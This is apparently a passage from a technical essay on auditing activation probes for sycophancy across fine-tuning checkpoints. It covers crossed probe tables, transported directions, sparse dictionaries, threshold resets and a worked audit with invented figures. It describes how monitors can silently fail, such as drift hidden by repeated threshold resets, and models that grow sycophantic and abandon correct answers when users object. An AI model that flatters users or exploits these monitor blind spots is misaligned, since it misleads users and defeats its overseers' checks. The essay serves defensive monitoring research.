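This correction can remove a real change. A model's activations on a stored reply may reflect both what the reply says and what the model is inclined to say next. If the model has become more sycophantic in everything it does, stored and new replies may all score higher, and the correction would subtract the increase the developer wants to find. Questionnaires have a similar problem. *Longitudinal measurement invariance of the Dutch Outcome Questionnaire-45 in a clinical sample* notes that if every question shifts by the same amount, the statistical model attributes the shift to the patients' condition, and the test for beta change misses it. With the frozen probe, too, the developer can't tell from the scores alone whether a uniform shift is alpha or beta change.

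Rotation is also harder to interpret than low congruence between two rounds of a questionnaire. The questions are the same in both rounds, so a new pattern of weights is evidence about how people understand them. But the coordinates of a model's activations can represent different things at each measurement, so a direction can rotate without any change in its meaning.

Disobedience doesn't fit the scheme well either. A model that refuses to flatter when instructed may understand flattery exactly as before. Its re-extracted direction rotates, which looks like gamma change, but only its response to the instruction has changed. The nearest equivalent would be employees who understand the questionnaire but decline to fill it in.

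Even with questionnaires, the three types are hard to separate. Schmitt and colleagues applied three methods to the same 110 students' ratings of a course, and only two gave reasonably similar conclusions. *Critical examination of current response shift methods* warns that a change in the importance of some questions can look like uneven recalibration, and vice versa.

A developer has an advantage over researchers who study self-ratings, because a saved copy of checkpoint 0 is a standard that doesn't change. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* explains that people who rate themselves are their own standard, and there is no external one to compare them with.

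## How can the possible explanations be told apart for a given model?

A developer who has kept every checkpoint can extract a trait direction from each one and apply it to the activations of all of them. This crossed design covers both the frozen probe and re-extraction, and adds comparisons that neither method includes.

### Every direction on every checkpoint

Let $s$ be the checkpoint that supplies the direction and $t$ the one that supplies the activations. For each pair, the developer computes the AUC, the class gap and the neutral score:

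$$g_{s,t}=v_t\cdot d_s,\qquad n_{s,t}=m_t\cdot d_s .$$

Every checkpoint reads the same stored texts. Put the directions in rows and the activations in columns.

- Row 0 is the frozen probe from checkpoint 0. Each other row uses another checkpoint's direction as the fixed ruler.
- The diagonal is re-extraction, with each direction applied to the checkpoint it came from.
- Within a column the activations stay the same, so any difference comes from the directions.
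- The cells below the diagonal apply later directions to earlier checkpoints. A high AUC there means that the earlier model already separated the texts along the later direction.

Six checkpoints give 36 cells, but the developer runs the texts through each checkpoint only once. The rest is dot products.

When the directions are differences of means, the class gaps can be calculated from their lengths and cosines, but the AUCs and neutral scores provide additional information. If neutral text scores higher at checkpoint 5 than at checkpoint 0 in every row, the rise doesn't depend on which direction is used to measure it.

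Published studies usually fill in only part of this table. The frozen and refitted probes in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* fill two cells of one column. *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026) fills the cells above the diagonal for probes that predict whether a model will solve a task. One kind of probe, trained at step 200,000 of OLMo 3's pretraining, still had an AUC of about 0.75 on the final checkpoint. The AUC of another kind fell from 0.67 to 0.56 on later checkpoints of the same model. A decline along a row can therefore come from a weakness in the probe.

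The table doesn't show why a direction turned, so the developer needs a second contrast set, written by a different author and in a different format. It could consist of finished replies that people have labelled as flattering or candid. If only the direction from the original set turns, the original prompts have probably taken on a new meaning for the model. A paraphrase of those prompts would be a poor second set, because its meaning would probably change too.

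Control directions, such as those for formality or length, show how far any direction turns. Graded replies show whether the model flatters more.

### Carrying the old direction into the new model

A third measure, the transported direction, separates a turn specific to sycophancy from a general change of coordinates. The developer runs neutral texts through both checkpoints and fits two linear maps, one in each direction:

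$$h_t(x)\approx M\,h_0(x)+b,\qquad h_0(x)\approx N\,h_t(x)+c .$$

A difference of means is a displacement between two activations, so the offset $b$ cancels and the old difference becomes $Mv_0$. A classifier's weights are a rule for turning an activation into a score, so they need the reverse map:

$$w\cdot h_0(x)+\beta\;\approx\;(N^{\top}w)\cdot h_t(x)+(w\cdot c+\beta).$$

The carried weights are $N^{\top}w$, and the classifier's offset $\beta$ changes too. Lee and Kondor's general rule is to undo the change of coordinates and then apply the old probe. The two formulas agree only when the map is a pure rotation or reflection.

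Researchers first used such maps between different models. *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) moved probes and steering vectors between models of different sizes. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, fitted maps between chat models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on 12,800 neutral texts, then used them to transfer directions for truthfulness and sentiment. The transferred classifiers kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUC of the target model's own classifiers, but only 65% to 79% of their separation between the classes. The transferred difference-of-means directions had 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target model's own.

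Checkpoints from one lineage should be easier to map to one another than models from three companies. The developer then compares the mapped difference $Mv_0$ with the re-extracted $v_t$.

| Old and re-extracted | Carried and re-extracted | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| High cosine | High cosine | Little has turned |
| Low cosine | High cosine | Neutral text turned in the same way |
| Low cosine | Low cosine | The change is specific to the trait texts, or the map is poor |
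| High cosine | Low cosine | The trait texts didn't follow a general change, or the map is poor |

A poor map is a real possibility. Sadeghi and Becker's maps explained 48% to 70% of the variance in new neutral texts but only 13% to 47% in the texts about truthfulness and sentiment. Neutral text rarely contains flattery, so its activations may hardly vary along the sycophancy direction, which leaves the regression little data for estimating how that direction changed. Ridge regression, the usual method, penalises large coefficients, so it shrinks the carried direction when such data are scarce. For checkpoints of one model, it seems better to penalise departures from the identity matrix, so that a direction stays the same without evidence of change.

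A high cosine can also mislead. In an exploratory test, *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) used a fitted map to transfer a direction for a user's intent from a Qwen model to a Llama model. The transferred direction had a cosine of 0.85 with Llama's own, although the map predicted new activations worse than a constant would have. The study had fitted the map on part of its intent-related material, so the map could align that one direction without describing the rest of the space. Steering Llama with the transferred direction raised the share of intents it honoured from 0.56 to 1.00, but a random direction of the same length also raised it, to 0.69.

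Directions can also match well because they were extracted from texts with the same wording. *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning* (2026) transferred emotion directions between versions of a model and found a median cosine of 0.972. Directions from two halves of the data within one version agreed less well, at 0.944 to 0.956, because each half has less data and because directions extracted from the same texts share the noise in those texts. Directions from layer 0, which mostly reflect the words themselves, transferred nearly as well as those from the study's chosen layer. The developer should therefore also compare directions extracted from texts on different topics at the two checkpoints.

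### What if the map absorbs a change in values?

If fine-tuning makes the model eager to please in everything it writes, including recipes and travel advice, its activations on neutral text also move, and the regression fits this movement as part of the map. A uniform shift goes into the offset $b$, which cancels from the carried difference. If the model has become more sensitive to signs of approval in every text, $M$ stretches along the sycophancy direction. In both cases, the carried direction matches the re-extracted one, so the developer wrongly concludes that only the coordinates have changed.

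The developer can reply to this objection by keeping all value-relevant text out of the fit and testing the map on it. For each such text, the residual is

$$e(x)=h_t(x)-M\,h_0(x)-b .$$

If the average residual on sycophancy texts has a large component along $v_t$, the model's representations of those texts have shifted in a way that its representations of neutral texts haven't. The comparison also needs residuals for texts on unrelated subjects, because a map fitted on neutral text may fit text on any specific subject badly.

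This reply works for changes confined to value-relevant text, but not for a change that affects all text equally, because the residual is then zero. The developer should therefore report the offset's component along the sycophancy direction instead of discarding it, and should also grade the model's answers. If the model now gives up correct answers twice as often, more than its coordinates have changed, even if the map fits well.

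*Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) gives a practical reason to test on value-relevant text. Wu taught a Qwen model to inflect words in seven languages, one after another, and compared three ways of storing the new knowledge: in a lookup table built into the model, in one LoRA adapter trained throughout, and in a fresh adapter for each language, merged into the weights before the next language. Wu measured drift as the typical size of the change in activations relative to their original size, and forgetting as the rise in the model's loss on a language after it has learned that language.

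| Where the knowledge goes | Drift on mathematics and code | Drift on learned languages | Forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | 21% | 39% | 0.305 |
| One shared adapter | 68% | 38% | 0.300 |
| Merged adapters | 50% | 30% | 0.157 |

The lookup table caused the least drift on mathematics and code, which none of the training taught, yet it caused as much forgetting as the shared adapter. Drift on a language's own texts, measured from the checkpoint taken just after the model learned that language, tracked forgetting much better, with a rank correlation of 0.85 across 18 combinations of language and method. These results concern grammar and come from a single training run per method, though a separate chain of updates on Llama-3-8B gave a correlation of 0.71.

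The choice of reference checkpoint matters just as much for values. Suppose round 2 of fine-tuning taught the model not to flatter, and round 5 undid this. Checkpoint 5 may then show no drift from checkpoint 0, but row 2 of the crossed table would show the reversal.

Wu also found that two drift measures gave conflicting results. On mathematics problems, direct drift was 97% for the shared adapter and 64% for the merged ones. By centred kernel alignment (CKA), the merged ones had drifted more, with a similarity to the original model of 0.13, compared with 0.37 for the shared adapter. CKA compares how the texts lie relative to one another and ignores rotation or uniform rescaling of the whole space, whereas direct drift counts both. Neither measure showed whether the model had become better or worse. The original model solved 71 of 128 problems, the shared-adapter model 32 and the merged-adapter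 model 94, and much of the difference came from whether the final answer was in a readable format.

### A fixed dictionary of features

Another approach doesn't use maps or require choosing the traits in advance. In *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) pooled activations from a small Qwen model and all its checkpoints during reinforcement learning on mathematics. They trained one sparse autoencoder on the pool and froze it. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, which here had 12,288 features. They measured a feature's drift as the change in its mean activation between the first and last checkpoints.

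This amounts to thousands of frozen probes, except that they don't all come from checkpoint 0. The dictionary is also trained on later checkpoints, so it can contain a feature that barely existed at the start.

Only about ten of the features drifted substantially, and about 86% of the total amplification occurred in the first 50 of 600 training steps. The amplified features mostly responded to formatting, such as paragraph breaks and arithmetic signs. The model's answers also improved more in format than in correctness. The share of correct answers in the required format rose from 5.0% to 17.5%, while the share of correct answers in any format rose only from 27.5% to 30.8%. When Du, Tang and colleagues added the amplified features to the original model's activations, the two shares reached 19.2% and 33.3%. Adding random directions had no such effect.

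A developer studying sycophancy should split the behavioural test in the same way, with one count for answers the model abandons when the user disagrees and another for flattering phrases. If only phrases such as "Great question!" became more common, that would be a change in style.

The dictionary could miss a change in values, because it failed to reproduce 52% of the variance in the original model's activations and 54% in the last checkpoint's. Other types of sparse dictionary found only partly similar features, with best-match cosines of about 0.30, compared with 0.05 for random directions. If the sycophancy direction rotated, one feature would weaken while another grew, which could look like one trait replacing another. Researchers can use the dictionary to identify traits that may have changed, then test each one with the crossed table.

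### A worked audit of three checkpoints

All figures in this example are invented. The developer has two contrast sets. Set A contains prompts that tell the model either to agree with the user or to correct mistakes. Set B contains stored replies that people labelled flattering or candid. The developer scales activations by checkpoint 0's standard deviations and corrects the cosines for sampling noise. The class gaps for set A, in standard deviations, are as follows.

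| Direction from | Activations of checkpoint 0 | Activations of checkpoint 1 | Activations of checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint 0 | 2.00 | 1.73 | 1.33 |
| Checkpoint 1 | 1.73 | 2.00 | 1.53 |
| Checkpoint 2 | 1.33 | 1.53 | 2.00 |

The other readings are:

| Reading | Checkpoint 0 | Checkpoint 1 | Checkpoint 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set A, cosine with checkpoint 0 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Set B, cosine with checkpoint 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
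| Control directions, median cosine with checkpoint 0 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Set A, cosine of carried and re-extracted directions | – | 0.99 | 0.76 |
| Set B, cosine of carried and re-extracted directions | – | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Neutral score along set A's original direction | 0 | 0 | 0.69 |
| Correct answers given up when a user objects | 22% | 23% | 37% |

At checkpoint 1, the frozen gap has fallen from 2.00 to 1.73. The diagonal has stayed at 2.00, which rules out weaker separation. The directions from both contrast sets have rotated, but the control directions have rotated by about the same amount, and the map fitted on neutral text accounts for nearly all of the rotation. The remaining explanation is a general change of coordinates. There is no sign of more sycophancy in the neutral scores or the model's behaviour.

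At checkpoint 2, the frozen gap has fallen again, to 1.33. This time the direction from set A has turned much further, while those from set B and the controls have stayed where they were at checkpoint 1. This suggests that the problem is in set A's prompts rather than in how the model encodes sycophancy. The developer reads the replies to the "agree" instruction and finds that 48% of them flatter the user, compared with 93% at checkpoint 0. Because the instruction no longer reliably produces flattery, the developer stops using set A to extract new directions.

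The neutral score has also risen, by 0.69 along checkpoint 0's direction and by 0.80 and 0.61 along the directions from checkpoints 1 and 2, so a change in the direction isn't the cause. The activations alone can't distinguish greater sycophancy from an unrelated shift. The behavioural test used 400 questions, so the rise from 23% to 37% is more than four times its standard error of about 3 points. The developer also runs the new replies through checkpoint 0, and they score higher on its sycophancy direction than its own replies did. Both results are consistent with greater sycophancy, though an unrelated shift may still account for part of the 0.69.

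The transported direction did not reveal this. For set B, it matched the re-extracted direction at 0.99 because the offset had absorbed the shift, as expected if the objection is right. The "agree" instruction would also have misled the developer, since the model flattered users less when asked to flatter them but gave in more often when they simply objected.

### When to reset a threshold

A developer who uses the probe as an alarm should reset its threshold when the probe still ranks texts well but flags a different share of stored candid replies. Shire and Kim offer a check that needs no new labels. From the stored harmless texts' scores, take the mean and standard deviation before the update, $\mu_0$ and $\sigma_0$, and after it, $\mu_1$ and $\sigma_1$. If $T$ is the threshold and $\bar\Phi$ the upper tail of the normal distribution, the estimated change in the flagged share is

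$$G=\frac{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_1)/\sigma_1\big)}{\bar\Phi\big((T-\mu_0)/\sigma_0\big)} .$$

The check flags a case if $G$ is at least 2 or at most 0.5. Across 156 combinations of update and layer, it flagged 92% of the cases in which the share had doubled or halved, and 10% of the others. A rule based on AUC flagged 2% of the cases in which the share had doubled or halved.

Resetting the threshold on 1,000 stored harmless prompts brought the false-positive rate back to within 2% of its target on average in each of nine settings. The stored set must be free of harmful prompts, because when ten of the 1,000 were high-scoring harmful ones, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) studies models after fine-tuning on a few harmful examples. In those models, resetting improved many frozen probes, but they still performed worse than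 they would have with the best possible threshold, and resetting made some probes worse.

### A chain of small updates

Resetting the threshold after every update can hide slow drift. Suppose the scores of a fixed set of candid replies follow a bell curve, the threshold flags 1% of them, and each of five updates raises all scores by a quarter of a standard deviation. After the first update the threshold flags 1.9%, just short of the doubling that would trigger an alert. The developer resets the threshold to flag 1% anyway. The same thing happens with the other four updates, so every comparison with the previous checkpoint looks harmless.

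The original threshold would have flagged 3.4% after the second update, enough to trigger the alarm, and 14% after the fifth. The total movement is 1.25 standard deviations. It might come from a general shift or from growing sycophancy, but a developer who compares only adjacent checkpoints would miss the total movement and so never investigate its cause.

To test whether small steps add up, Wu divides the squared total drift by the sum of the squared drifts of the separate steps. The ratio is 5 for five equal steps in the same direction, 1 if the steps are perpendicular, and below 1 if they partly cancel. On mathematics problems it was 0.15 for the lookup table, 0.41 for merged adapters and 0.56 for the shared adapter. In that chain, adding up the changes from each step would have overstated the total drift. A developer can tell whether step-by-step measurements overstate or understate the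 total only by comparing the model with its starting point.

### When to re-extract, and why to keep the original probe

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, found that storing a model's weights in fewer bits left most frozen probes intact, while fine-tuning often weakened them. Probes for private information weakened most, and probes for refusal held up comparatively well. Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning.

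Re-extraction is worthwhile when a new direction separates held-out texts clearly better than the old one on the same activations and the second contrast set gives the same result. If the direction from only one set has turned, as at checkpoint 2 in the audit, the developer should fix the prompts first.

A map between the checkpoints can sometimes replace re-extraction. Duan repaired every probe that needed it by mapping the new activations back to the old ones, without labels. But Shire and Kim point out that Duan counted a repair as a success if it recovered half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70, which doesn't test the threshold. In their own tests, ridge maps preserved the AUC but left the false-positive rate more than 1.5 times too high or too low in all 27 settings. Maps restricted to rotations and reflections left it that far off in 13 settings. So a developer who maps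 the activations still has to check the threshold.

The developer should run the new probe alongside the original, keeping the original's direction, scaling constants and threshold fixed. Scores along different directions aren't on the same scale, so a developer who replaces the probe at each update can compare only adjacent checkpoints. Later changes in what the extraction prompts evoke also can't alter the original's stored direction. Keeping the original probe requires storing only a few thousand numbers. Checkpoint 0 takes far more storage, but the developer needs it to fit a map between the old and new models' activations, run the old model on new replies, and apply a later direction to the earlier activations.
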